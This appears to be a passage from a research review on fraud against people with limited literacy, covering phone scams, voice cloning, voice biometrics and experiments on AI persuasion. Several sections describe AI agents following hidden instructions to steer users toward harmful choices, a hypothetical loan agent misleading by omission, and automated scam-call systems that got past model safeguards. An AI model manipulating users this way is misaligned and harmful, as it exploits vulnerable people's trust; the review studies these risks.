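The largest of these interview studies, *We Even Borrowed Money From Our Neighbor* (Razaq et al., 2021), covered 96 people in Pakistan: 71 victims of fraud by text or phone call, seven non-victims, 15 mobile money agents and three officials from agencies that investigate such fraud. The victims had lost money to fake prize draws, fake benefit payments, people posing as bank officials and people who feigned romantic interest before asking for money. Because the researchers sought out victims, the interviews show how the frauds work but not how often they succeed.

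The Pakistani newspaper Dawn describes a fake bank call to a man named Haseeb. The caller asked him some questions to confirm his bank details and then asked for his ATM PIN. Within five minutes of giving it, Haseeb had lost 60,000 Pakistani rupees in three transactions. He blamed himself for being "stupid".

Other people who spoke to Dawn had received similar calls from people who knew which bank they used. Most of the calls came from ordinary mobile numbers, but two people said their bank's official number had appeared on their phone. Seeing that number would reassure someone who can read digits and has memorized it.

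The Kenyans surveyed by Doğan and colleagues described how they had spotted scams. The most common method, mentioned 32 times, was to check whether a message came from M-PESA's official number. Eleven checked whether their balance had changed, and ten used spam-detection tools on their phones. Nine tried to confirm who had contacted them. One had received a text giving a new account for the rent and called the number, which was switched off.

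A person who can read only digits could in principle check a sender's number or a balance. But the survey cannot show whether they do, because its respondents were mostly young, well-educated smartphone users, and the researchers recruited them through interviews and links shared on WhatsApp and Facebook.

One respondent used a check that requires no reading. When an acquaintance got in touch, the respondent asked for the acquaintance's home name, a traditional name that people in the community use. A stranger would be unlikely to know it, even if he could imitate a voice well.

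Victims also describe getting little help afterwards. The Indian vendors in Jain's study had sent large sums to fraudsters who threatened them in messages. They turned to the payment companies' customer service, the recruiters who had signed them up, and their own families, with mixed results. A few bought cheap webcams, photographed customers who had cheated them, and put the pictures up at their stalls.

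### Helpers and shop agents

Some of the people who operate a phone for others cheat them, as the Ugandan shop agents did with their "office fee". Jain, Varanasi and Dell also interviewed ten agents who signed up street vendors for payment companies. Some agents pressed vendors to hand over their smartphones, and some then entered the wrong bank details, which would send the vendor's takings to another account. The companies' pay scheme helps explain why vendors got so little support. Agents had daily targets and earned 80 to 120 rupees for each stage of a sign-up, but nothing once the vendor was signed up, so taking extra time to teach vendors to spot forged messages would have cost them money.

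People who pay by fingerprint can still depend on a helper. India's Aadhaar-enabled payments let people withdraw cash from a local agent with a fingerprint instead of a card or PIN. Customers don't need to read anything, but they must trust the agent to enter the right amount. In their returns, the banks reported 3,319 frauds in the Aadhaar category in 2025–26, up from 366 a year earlier. That was more than half of all the digital payment frauds in the returns, although the average loss was only about 6,600 rupees. The returns don't identify the culprits, so some of these frauds may have involved stolen identity data rather than a dishonest agent.

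Fraud by relatives is the hardest to count. A son who knows his mother's PIN can take her money in a transaction that looks normal to the bank. Jain and colleagues cite research showing that some families share payment apps on men's phones. This lets women use services they otherwise couldn't, but it also gives the phone's owner control of the money. A woman in this position may never find out that money is missing, or may not want to accuse her family.

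A voice agent should therefore be compared with these helpers, not with an honest clerk who never makes mistakes. It won't demand an "office fee" for itself, and users can keep their PINs private.

But a human helper also offers things that a voice agent may not. A shop agent knows his customers and needs them to come back. If he is honest, he can tell a frightened customer that the "bank official" on her phone is a fraud. Doğan et al. want mobile money agents to run regular fraud-awareness campaigns, an idea earlier researchers had proposed for people in rural areas and people without smartphones. Agents may now have more time for this work, since Storchi reports that each one serves an average of 19 active accounts, down from 28 in 2021.

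A dishonest shop agent can steal only from his own customers, but a single fault in a voice agent, or a single successful attack on it, could affect everyone who uses it. An average error rate would not show this difference, so a fair trial would have to measure the worst losses as well as the typical ones.

### What the figures leave out

The official Indian counts do not record whether the victims could read, so the closest substitutes are age and sex. *Cyber Fraud* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, gives the home ministry's figures for financial cyber fraud in 2025. Older people made 103,488 complaints and lost 4,005 crore rupees, an average of about 387,000 rupees per complaint. Women of all ages made 463,114 complaints and lost 3,765 crore, an average of about 81,000. These averages partly reflect how much money people had to lose, so they are a poor guide to who is easiest to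 deceive.

Women made only about one in six of the 2.8 million complaints that year, although they make up two-thirds of the world's adults without basic literacy. They may fall victim less often because fewer of them have their own phones and accounts. They may also report fraud less often, or have a male relative report it for them. The complaints alone cannot show which explanation is right.

Mobile money providers have the same blind spot. Most of them detect fraud through customers' complaints, according to the GSMA's 2025 report, as quoted in Commsrisk's *Mobile Money Providers Have Low Opinion of Effectiveness of Law Enforcement*. A customer who can't read her messages and has nobody to check them for her may never notice the fraud, and then the provider may never learn of it either. Even customers who notice may blame themselves, as Haseeb did, and keep quiet.

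Police records cover even less of the fraud. Indians made 6.6 million complaints of financial cyber fraud between 2021 and 2025, but the police opened cases for only about 195,000, or 3%, according to *Cyber fraud reporting system helped save Rs 11K crore since 2021* (Ranjan, 2026). In 2024 the police recorded 723 cases of e-wallet or UPI fraud and 1,264 of fraud by phone call (The Pioneer, *Telangana ranked first in cyber fraud*, 2026). Banks and payment firms counted more than a million UPI frauds in roughly the same period. Almost two-thirds of the police cases for all kinds of cyber fraud came from Telangana, which has about 3% of India's population, probably because its police register complaints that other states' police do not.

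India has a telephone helpline for fraud, 1930, which people can use without reading or writing. The ministry's awareness campaigns use both radio and text messages, but the text messages are of little use to people who can't read them. NPCI also runs a campaign on television and radio in 12 languages, which is more likely to reach people with limited literacy.

Banks recovered only 6.66% of the money involved in reported digital payment frauds between April 2021 and September 2025, according to Business Today's *Digital payment frauds* (2026). The central bank's draft rules would give customers five days from the day of the fraud to report it, and VOICE objects that this deadline would exclude vulnerable customers. A woman who waits for a visiting relative to read her messages could miss the deadline before she knows that she has lost anything.

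## How do synthetic and cloned voices change impersonation?

Voice cloning makes it much easier for a fraudster to phone a woman, pose as her son and exploit her trust in him, because software can generate speech in a particular person's voice from a recording of that person. Fraudsters can also use generic synthetic voices, which don't imitate anyone in particular. These mainly make ordinary scam calls cheaper, because a program can pose as a bank official on many calls at once.

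### What cloning needs, and in which languages it works

Cloning software reduces a voice to a compact description of how it sounds, then applies that description to new speech, as *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) explains. The new speech can start as typed text or as a recording of another speaker, whose voice the software replaces. Engineers call the second method voice conversion, and they were using it some 65 years before today's generative AI, according to *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023). Newer tools sound far better. They need only a few seconds of someone's speech, according to the Acoustical Society of America's *AI voices are easier to understand than human voices* (2026), which also reports that clones were easier to follow than human voices in background noise. In a crowded market, that would help both honest voice agents and fraudsters.

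It is less clear how well cloning works in the languages that people with limited literacy speak. Researchers have run most listening tests in English and a few in Mandarin or German, and none of the tests described below used an Indian or African language. Bajaj Finserv's bot, which sells loans in six languages, suggests that synthetic speech in Indian languages is at least good enough for business. A convincing clone must also match how the person talks. A son who speaks a village dialect at home would sound odd to his mother in textbook Hindi, and dialects without a written form are hard for software that starts from typed text, though not for voice conversion. Commercial tools have also been cruder for some regions than others. The experiments in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) used a tool that offered Indian-accented English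 but had a single label, "African", for the accents of a whole continent.

### Can listeners hear the difference?

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 people in the United States could tell human from synthetic voices in the opening lines of scam calls. Participants heard 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds and labeled each one "AI", "human" or "unsure". Two human speakers and two commercial synthetic voices read the same four scripts, about bank fraud, tax fraud, a lottery and a prize, once calmly and once urgently.

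Participants correctly identified whether a voice was human or AI 37.5% of the time. "Human" was the most common answer for six of the eight synthetic clips, and "AI" was the most common for five of the eight human ones. On five of these eleven clips, "very confident" was the most common confidence rating. Participants tended to take an "um" or a pause as a sign of a human speaker, but the researchers had written the same hesitations into the scripts for both kinds of voice. The nine participants who had attended cybersecurity awareness programmes still got an average of 9.6 of the 16 clips wrong.

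Bhatti and colleagues counted every "unsure" as a wrong answer, so the score of 37.5% doesn't show that participants did worse than guessing. Someone who answered "unsure" on a quarter of the clips and guessed on the rest would also score 37.5% on average. Only 22 people took part, 20 of them with a degree, and the scripts were American. The synthetic voices were generic, so nobody heard a clone of a person they knew.

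The researchers also calculated d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which separates the ability to hear a difference from a general tendency to be suspicious. It compares the share of synthetic clips that a listener labels synthetic (the hit rate) with the share of real clips that she also labels synthetic (the false-alarm rate). Each share becomes a position on the standard normal curve, on which 50% is 0 and 84% is about 1, and d′ is the difference between the two positions:

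d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Bhatti's participants could barely tell real voices from synthetic ones. Their d′, which measures this ability separately from any bias toward one answer, was about 0. An unbiased listener with a d′ of 1 would be right about 69% of the time on an even mix of real and synthetic clips. A listener who labels 90% of all clips synthetic, whether they are or not, catches 90% of the fakes but still has a d′ of 0.

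In larger tests, listeners have been somewhat better at telling real voices from synthetic ones. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 American speakers with a commercial service and asked 300 listeners whether individual clips were real. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments through an online game with voices from 138 synthesis systems. The table gives the d′ values that Lavan's and Bhatti's teams reported. The other two values are approximate because they are calculated from average scores.

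| Test | Listeners | Synthetic voices | Right about real voices | Right about synthetic voices | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | Clones | 67% | 61% | about 0.7 |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | Mixed | 64% | 71% | about 0.9 |
| Lavan and colleagues | 50 | Clones | 62% | 42% | 0.10 |
| Lavan and colleagues | 50 | Generic | 81% | 59% | 1.30 |
| Bhatti and colleagues | 22 | Generic, reading scam scripts | – | – | about 0 |

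Listeners in Lavan's study could usually tell generic synthetic voices from human ones, but could hardly do so for cloned voices. Bhatti's generic voices were harder to detect than Lavan's, perhaps because they had added hesitations, though the difference may also be due to Bhatti's small sample.

Müller and Choong compared their results with a similar game from 2021. Players were about as good as before at spotting fakes, but their accuracy on real voices had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1%. These averages imply that players got worse at telling the two apart (d′ fell from about 1.2 to 0.9), possibly because the newer game contained more convincing voices. Müller and Choong instead conclude that people hear the flaws in synthetic speech as well as before but have become more suspicious of everything. Players spotted only 61% of the voices from commercial services, which are the easiest for a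 fraudster to obtain. The game was in English and attracted mostly younger volunteers.

Practice makes people slightly better at recognising fake voices. Müller and Choong's players were told the right answer after every clip, and their accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among those who had played more than 15. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 30 Mandarin speakers heard labelled examples of real and cloned voices for about 12 minutes. Their brain activity began to differ between the two kinds of speech, but they hardly got better at telling them apart.

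Relying on sound doesn't seem to make people better at detecting cloned voices. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 earlier papers, five of which found accuracies between 60% and 80%. The two that tested blind and low-vision listeners found only about 50% to 60%. Nobody has run the same test with people who cannot read, but there is little reason to expect them to do better.

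### Recognising someone you know

All these tests asked people whether a voice was real, but a mother who answers the phone is more likely to wonder whether the caller is her son. In a second experiment, Barrington and colleagues played pairs of clips to 304 other listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without mentioning AI. The typical listener answered yes for 83% of the pairs that combined a person's real voice with its clone. The figure was 100% for two real clips of the same person and 11% for clips of two people with similar voices.

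These listeners had heard each speaker for only a few seconds. A mother who has heard her son for decades might notice a flaw that a stranger would miss. But the review by Gohsen's team describes an experiment in which participants heard a clone of a university professor they knew, and they recognised it as a clone in only 37% of cases. The experiment used only one professor, so it is weak evidence of how well people detect clones of their relatives. Real victims may also do worse than the listeners in these experiments, because they are usually frightened and hear the voice over a phone line, which carries less of it than a clean recording. Gohsen's own experiment, with 30 people, found that an easy memory task did not generally make listeners worse at spotting clones, but such a task does little to reproduce the stress of hearing that a relative is in hospital.

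### A thousand urgent calls

Even a listener with a fairly good ear would gain little from listening for clones, because most urgent calls from relatives are real. Suppose people in a district receive 1,000 urgent calls from family members asking for money, and 10 of them use cloned voices (an invented figure, since nobody has counted). Suppose also that a listener becomes suspicious of 60% of the clones and 40% of the real calls. That is a d′ of about 0.5, close to what Barrington's listeners managed.

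| | Cloned calls | Real calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listener is suspicious | 6 | 396 | 402 |
| Listener believes the caller | 4 | 594 | 598 |

Of the 402 suspicious calls, 6 are clones, about 1.5%. If the listener hangs up whenever a voice sounds wrong, she stops six thieves but misses four, and she also refuses 396 relatives who need help. She would probably soon stop acting on her suspicions. If 100 of the 1,000 calls were cloned, 60 of the 420 calls she suspected would be clones, about 14%.

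Software would have the same problem to a lesser degree. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time. If it were equally accurate on real and cloned voices, it would flag about 64 of the original 1,000 calls, and only about nine of those would be clones. When a voice seems suspicious, it is therefore better to check with the relative another way, such as by calling back, than to refuse the request.

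### Cases, and how anyone knows that a clone was involved

In August 2026, Indian media reported that a 67-year-old man in Kolkata had received a call from someone who sounded exactly like an acquaintance named Ajoy. The caller said that a relative was in a private hospital and needed money urgently. The man transferred 95,990 rupees (about $1,000) in less than an hour. *When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026), a newspaper column, presents this as voice cloning. Its evidence is that the real Ajoy said he had never called. That proves someone impersonated him, but the column mentions no recording or technical test that would show how.

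The evidence in a second case is similar. A 50-year-old security guard in Bhopal got a call on 30 September from someone who sounded like his friend, asked for 15,000 rupees and sent a QR code. The guard sent 5,000 rupees that day, 10,000 the next, and another 20,000 when the caller rang again. He discovered the fraud when he phoned his friend's real number to ask about repayment. The Free Press Journal's *Bhopal Cyber Fraud* (2026) describes the voice only as a suspected clone, and the police are investigating.

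The callers in both cases may well have used cloned voices, but a good mimic or a stranger with a similar voice could also have fooled the victims. Barrington's listeners mistook two different people for the same speaker in about a ninth of the pairs. A caller who says he is Ajoy also encourages the listener to hear Ajoy. And victims have some reason to prefer the explanation that the voice was a perfect copy, because it is less embarrassing.

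Investigators can be certain that a voice was cloned when they find the people who made the recording. In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received an automated call in President Biden's voice that told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Barrington and colleagues report that a political consultant was behind the call and that a magician received $150 to make the audio, using a service that offers cloning for as little as $5 a month. Nobody lost money to the call, but it shows that cloning a famous voice was already cheap.

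India has no separate national figure for voice-cloning fraud, according to Seth. The cases in the press are evidence that victims and police now consider cloning a plausible explanation, but they do not show how common such fraud is.

### Why this matters more for people who rely on calls

Neither Indian report describes the victim's reading ability. The link between literacy and the risk from voice cloning is inferred from what people can check, and no experiment has tested it.

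Being able to read doesn't train people to recognize fake voices. The people in the listening tests did badly, although nearly all of them could read. But a reader who doubts a voice can check whether the caller's number is saved under a name, look through earlier messages, or notice that the payment is going to a stranger. The Bhopal guard's QR code led to an account that wasn't his friend's, and some payment apps would have given him a chance to notice by showing the payee's name. Someone who keeps in touch through calls and voice notes, as many of Ujjivan's customers do, has fewer such clues, so a familiar voice is one of her main ways to tell who is contacting her. Voice notes are also easier to fake than conversations, because the recipient can't interrupt with a question, and somebody could copy the recordings that she or her relatives send.

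A familiar accent may add to the trust, since Lavan's British listeners rated British-accented voices as more real than American ones.

People who can't read often have good spoken ways of checking a stranger, such as asking for a home name, which one Kenyan in the last section used. These checks can still expose a cloned voice, because cloning copies how a person sounds but not what they know, such as what the family ate at the last wedding. But the questions help a mother only if she thinks of them during the call, and hearing her son's voice makes her feel that she doesn't need to ask.

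In *Evaluating AI-Enabled deception vulnerability amongst Sub-Saharan-Africa migrants*, Oluwasanya (2026) surveyed 31 migrants, almost all from Nigeria and living mostly in Britain and the United States. All had at least a bachelor's degree, so the survey could not test whether education predicted harm. It measured vulnerability rather than financial losses, using an index that combined worry about scams, recent targeting by a scammer, low confidence in spotting AI content and little effort to verify messages.

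Oluwasanya reports that recent targeting was the strongest predictor of vulnerability, and that confidence and verification were protective. But the vulnerability index already included all three, so they were bound to predict it. Confidence was also self-rated, and Bhatti's participants show that self-rated confidence can mean little. Nearly a quarter of the migrants said they had been targeted in the past year by a scam involving someone in their home country. The paper calls these scams AI-enabled, although the question did not mention AI. The survey is best read as evidence that fraudsters exploit ties between migrants and their families, which matters because families often receive the money migrants send by phone.

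### Automated scam calls

Researchers have also built systems that hold the whole conversation, two of which Bhatti and colleagues summarise. ViKing connects a language model to speech synthesis and a telephone line, and in controlled experiments it got people to reveal sensitive information at substantial rates. ScamAgent keeps track of what the person said earlier and splits a fraudulent goal into smaller steps over several turns. The underlying models' safeguards did not always work. These laboratory results provide little evidence of how often criminals use such systems or whether the systems work as well in Hindi or Hausa.

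For people with limited literacy, the main effect of synthetic voices is probably to make fraudulent calls cheaper. Someone who can't read is a poor target for a fraudulent text message, so the fraudster has to phone, and a ten-minute call may not be worthwhile for the few hundred rupees in a labourer's account. A program that makes thousands of calls at once can make such small sums worthwhile. It could also let a gang reach people whose language none of its members speak, if the synthetic speech is good enough.

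Even a listener who could always recognise a synthetic voice could not tell from the voice alone whether a call was fraudulent, because honest institutions now use synthetic voices too. Some of Bhatti's participants assumed that a call about a bank account was automated because banks commonly use such systems, and lenders in India do phone customers with voice agents.

### The voice as a bank password

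Some banks use a customer's voice as authentication, as does the Indian prototype V-Pay. A bank's software turns the caller's voice into a list of numbers, compares it with the list from a sample the customer recorded earlier, and accepts the caller if the two are close enough. Barrington and colleagues used the same kind of software, with 192 numbers per clip, to find the most similar-sounding pairs of speakers for their experiment.

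A bank that checks callers by voice has to decide how closely a caller must match the voice on file. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) argues that a voice is not a unique imprint of a person, despite the popular comparison with a fingerprint. The same woman sounds different when she has a cold or is shouting over traffic, so a very strict system would lock her out of her own account. A more tolerant system leaves more room for impostors, including those using a clone made to match her voice. Reports that cloning had fooled banks' voice checks were already circulating in 2023, according to *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection*.

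Banks can add software that looks for signs of synthetic speech. Müller and Choong's detector easily beat their human players, but its accuracy fell to about 84% on two of the newer families of synthesis systems. Detectors like it often fail on systems that weren't in their training data. Asking the caller to repeat a random phrase stops a thief who only has an old recording, but not one whose software can speak any phrase.

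Voice checks spare people with limited literacy from typing or remembering anything, but this advantage is limited because many people who can't read can still key in a PIN. A customer can also keep a PIN secret and change it after a theft, whereas other people hear her voice and she cannot replace it. Banks could reduce the risk by accepting a voice only from the customer's registered phone, so that a stranger with a clone would also need the handset. That would not stop a relative or shop agent who regularly operates the phone for her and has many chances to record her voice.

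## Can a spoken agent steer its user's choices?

Companies as well as fraudsters can gain from steering a customer's choices. A lender may instruct its voice agent to sell loans, and a customer who cannot read the terms has to rely on what the agent tells her. Experiments since 2025 show that language models can change people's opinions, purchases and investment choices. Nearly all of these experiments used typed conversations with people who could read, so they are only indirect evidence about phone calls with people who have limited literacy.

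### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Suppose a woman asks a lender's voice agent about borrowing 10,000 rupees for a sewing machine. The agent informs her if it says, "You would pay 1,000 rupees a month for 12 months. That is 12,000 in all, and each late payment costs 200 more." It persuades her if it adds an honest reason to borrow, such as "If the machine earns you 1,500 rupees a month, it will cover the instalment and leave you 500." It manipulates her if it says, "This offer ends tonight, and the other women in your group have already signed," when the offer has no deadline and nobody has signed.

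*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence meant to change what people believe or do. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that they can weigh. Manipulation deliberately bypasses their reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. By this definition, the call about the fake deadline wrongs her even if she turns the loan down, because it was meant to stop her from thinking the decision through.

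An agent can also manipulate a user without saying anything false. Suppose the lender offers a second loan for the same 10,000 rupees, at 700 rupees a month for 20 months. The borrower repays 14,000 rupees in all, 2,000 more than on the first loan. If the lender has told its agent to push the more expensive loan, the agent can truthfully call it "the one with the smaller instalment" and leave out the total.

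### What happened in typed conversations

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a closely related question. In the study, 116 people chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop for an imaginary customer, while another 117 dealt with emotional problems. Each shopping choice had four options: one that suited the customer's needs and budget, a product that might not exist, a product with expensive features the customer didn't need, and a cheap-looking one with a subscription attached. Participants rated the options, exchanged at least ten messages with an AI agent, and rated them again.

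When the agent had hidden instructions to push a bad option, participants moved to a harmful choice in 61.4% of cases, compared with 28.3% with a neutral agent. (The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures, 62.3% and 35.8%.) Giving the agent a list of psychological tactics made no difference. Most participants didn't notice anything wrong. Among those whose agent had only the hidden instructions, 87% called it helpful and 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

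The customer and the money were imaginary, and the researchers gave the agent each participant's personality test results, which a bank would not normally have. All participants had at least a high-school education and had used AI assistants before.

Akbulut's team ran a larger experiment with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the finance part, 3,309 of them, including 900 in India, divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. A third read six cards that favoured one fund. The rest chatted with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to promote one fund. In half of these chats, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. The percentages below come from the paper's counts.

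| Result | Cards | Chat, hidden goal only | Chat, hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the promoted fund after first preferring the other | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Moved much further towards the promoted fund after first leaning that way | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Staked a bonus payment on their final choice | 52% | 60% | 62% |

The paper reports these results as odds ratios. After the chat with a hidden goal, 62% of people switched, compared with 35% after the cards. The odds of switching were therefore about 1.65 after the chat and 0.54 after the cards, a ratio of 3.05, although the share of people who switched less than doubled.

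The manipulative tactics added little, as in Sabour's experiment. In the public policy part of the study, Akbulut and colleagues found such tactics in 30% of the model's replies when they asked for them and in 9% when they did not, but both versions changed about as many minds. A lender might therefore be able to steer borrowers just by telling its agent to sell a particular loan, without telling it to manipulate anyone.

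The effect varied greatly by subject and country. On health supplements, chatting with the model worked little better than the cards and sometimes worse. Indian participants responded differently from British and American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, so British results are a poor guide to Indian ones.

### Facts, donations and signatures

The largest experiments have been about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models. Conversations changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word written message did. The most effective instruction to the models was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

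Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were wrong and whether people felt it had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally persuasive.

That study compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations. On a scale of 0 to 100, AI moved opinions by about 14 points and elite competitive debaters by about 8. An earlier review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), found no consistent difference between models and people, but the newer experiment is larger and tested stronger models against experts. People who had a £1 bonus to keep or give to charity gave 21 pence more than a control group after talking to the AI, and 7 pence more after talking to professional fundraisers.

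Getting people to act may take a different skill from changing their minds. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether conversations with AI could get 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Filling the conversation with facts about the issue was the most effective way to change opinions but the least effective way to get signatures. Helping people plan how they would act, or starting with a small request and building up, worked better. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

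If borrowing works the same way, a sales agent has the most influence over people who already want the money. It only has to get them to say yes during the call, without convincing them that the loan is a good one. The effects on opinion faded from about 13 points to 2 after five to ten months, but that would be too late to help a borrower who had signed on the day.

### Does it work by voice?

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 British adults to rate, on a scale from 0 to 10, whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most participants then talked aloud with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about ten minutes and could interrupt it. The researchers told the model to hold one view or the other, or gave it no position, but never told it to persuade. A control group recorded their own views instead.

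People who talked to the model that argued "not far enough" moved about one point towards that view, compared with the control group. Those who talked to the model that argued "too far" moved 0.4 points the other way. Even the model without a position moved people 0.4 points towards "not far enough". A bank's voice agent might likewise have a bias that nobody at the bank chose, though opinions about feminism are very different from opinions about loans.

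The study shows that a spoken agent can change minds, but it did not test a typed version, and Frantzi and colleagues describe the evidence comparing speech with typing as sparse. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports an experiment with both. A model persuaded people more than a control conversation did, whether they typed or spoke. But the spoken group had only 24 people, and they could read a transcript on the screen as they talked.

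Speech might make AI less persuasive because it is slower than text. In the 2026 contest with debaters, the AI sent replies of about 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to about 55 words and made it wait a minute and a half, as a human typist would, its lead over the debaters disappeared. It was still as persuasive as debaters who had trained against it.

A phone call falls between the fast and slowed AIs in word count. Over six or seven replies, the fast AI wrote roughly 1,900 words and the slowed one about 350. In Frantzi's spoken conversations, the two speakers together said about 1,300. So a voice agent probably loses part of the advantage of producing more words, but keeps enough of it to sell effectively.

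None of these experiments measured how far a voice agent can sway people with limited literacy. A simple trial could offer such callers the two sewing-machine loans, with imaginary money. Half would hear a neutral agent and half would hear one instructed to push the more expensive loan. The difference between the groups in how many chose that loan would measure the agent's influence.

### What listening takes away

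Even an agent that says nothing false has more control over a listener than over a reader, for several reasons, some better supported by evidence than others.

A caller can hear only a few options, because a phone agent has to go through them one at a time, while a screen can show ten loans side by side. If each loan has an amount, an instalment, a number of months and a late fee, five loans make twenty figures to remember. *Challenges in Supporting Exploratory Search through Voice Assistants* (Ma and Liu, 2020), a position paper from two Google employees, notes that taking in information is harder by ear than by eye. A designer would sensibly cut the list to two or three loans, but the lender would decide which ones, and the caller would know only about those. The agent in Sabour's study moved participants to a bad option most of the time, even though they had seen all four options in writing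 before they talked to it.

The order of the options may also affect her choice. She might judge the rest against the first loan she hears, or remember the last one best. Smalle's memory experiment suggests that people who never learned to read would have more trouble with a spoken list, but it doesn't show which position has the advantage, so the effect of order on loan choices is a hypothesis. A lender could easily test it by shuffling the order over thousands of calls, and keep whichever order sold the most expensive loans.

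The caller also can't skim the terms or go back to them. To see that paying 700 rupees a month over a longer period costs more in total than paying 1,000, she has to remember both instalments and both lengths, then multiply twice in her head. A reader can work this out slowly on paper or ask a neighbour to do it. The caller can ask the agent to repeat itself, but the agent chooses the wording each time. The evidence here is fairly good but indirect. Listeners in the dictation experiments missed about half of the errors when software read their sentences back to them.

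Amitabh Nag, the head of Bhashini, told ThePrint that farmers' loan applications used to take two to three months, partly because farmers had to get their land records translated, and now take a day. The speed helps a farmer who needs seed, but it leaves a literate relative less time to check the terms for him.

Users may feel that hanging up on a friendly voice is rude, though this is mostly a hypothesis. Frantzi's paper cites older research in which people applied ordinary social rules to computers, and in which flattery from a computer worked much like flattery from a person. In Uganda, customers who could not read felt unable to object when shop agents charged them an unofficial fee. But they would have to face those shop agents again, and some customers may find it easier to hang up on a machine than to refuse a neighbour.

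### Agents that already sell loans

The best-known example in India is Navana.ai's bot for Bajaj Finserv. ThePrint claims, without giving a source, that the bot closes 150 crore rupees of personal loans a month. The claim appears alongside an interview with Navana's co-founder. Some of the borrowers would presumably have taken loans anyway, so the total doesn't show how many the bot persuaded. ThePrint also doesn't report how many people the bot called, how many loans it sold, how many borrowers fell behind or how many could read a loan agreement.

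Aditya Sethi, chief product officer of Awaaz.De, a company that helps lenders communicate with poorer customers, told ThePrint that microfinance field staff are mostly men, because of the long hours and travel, while most borrowers are women. He said that female AI voices, which are designed to sound empathetic and patient, give these women "a sense of comfort and familiarity". Sethi's company has an interest in saying so, and he cited no measurements. Still, a woman might plausibly ask a female voice about a missed payment when she would be embarrassed to ask a man. The same comfort might make her less inclined to question what the voice offers her.

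The only test with people of limited literacy was very small. Aribandi, Agrawal and Chakraborty (2021), in *Evaluating Trust in the Context of Conversational Information Systems*, asked five Indians with little schooling to try four versions of a Hindi voice bot that answered questions about farming. The plainest version had a male voice and went straight to the point. Two others had cartoon faces and greeted users by name, and differed only in gender. All five participants preferred the female one, which they found more pleasant and easier to understand, and they liked the personal greetings. The researchers didn't test whether the voice affected anyone's decisions.

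Warmth may also be less persuasive than people assume. Frantzi's team found flattery and excessive agreement in about nine out of ten of the model's conversations. People felt more understood and more persuaded when the model flattered them, but the team detected no link between flattery and how far their opinions moved. The comparison is weak because so few conversations were free of flattery, and it covered the model's words rather than its tone of voice.

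A lender can also choose the voice's accent. Lavan's British listeners found British-accented voices more real than American ones, so a lender might do better with a voice from the customer's own region. These studies did not test whether a familiar accent sells more loans.

Raoul Nanavati, Navana's co-founder, expects voice banking to become "highly personalised" to each customer's language and history with the business. In the political experiments, giving a model personal information such as people's age, party and existing views added less than one point to its effect. But the researchers didn't have access to people's bank accounts. A lender's agent could know that a customer's balance runs out on the 20th of each month and call her on the 21st, and that timing might matter much more than the wording.

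Ujjivan Small Finance Bank eventually wants its customers to open accounts, repay loans and make investments by talking to a bot, which would then both explain loans and sell them.

### Trust and distrust

Some people with limited literacy don't know they are talking to a machine. Medhi's participants, for example, answered a recording as if it were a person. A modern agent that replies sensibly would give such users even less reason to suspect a machine.

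Aribandi's five users judged the bot mainly by whether it understood them. Whenever it misheard a question, they rated it low on trust, whichever voice it used. Users can reasonably judge whether a machine works by whether it understands them, but they learn little from this about whose interests it serves. An agent with excellent speech recognition could win a customer's trust and then sell her the 14,000-rupee loan.

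Trust in a voice might also break easily. Ma and Liu hypothesize that a human-like voice raises people's expectations, so they give up on the assistant sooner after a mistake. If so, an early misunderstanding would protect some customers from a sales pitch but also drive them away from an honest adviser.

Many people are wary from the start, including the rural Indians whom NPCI described and the Pakistani women who told the GSMA that they preferred cash. Aribandi and colleagues cite earlier research by Medhi, who concluded that such services were hard to introduce to people with low literacy because they lacked faith in technology. These people might refuse to discuss a loan with a machine, whereas participants in the persuasion experiments had agreed to take part and in most cases were paid.

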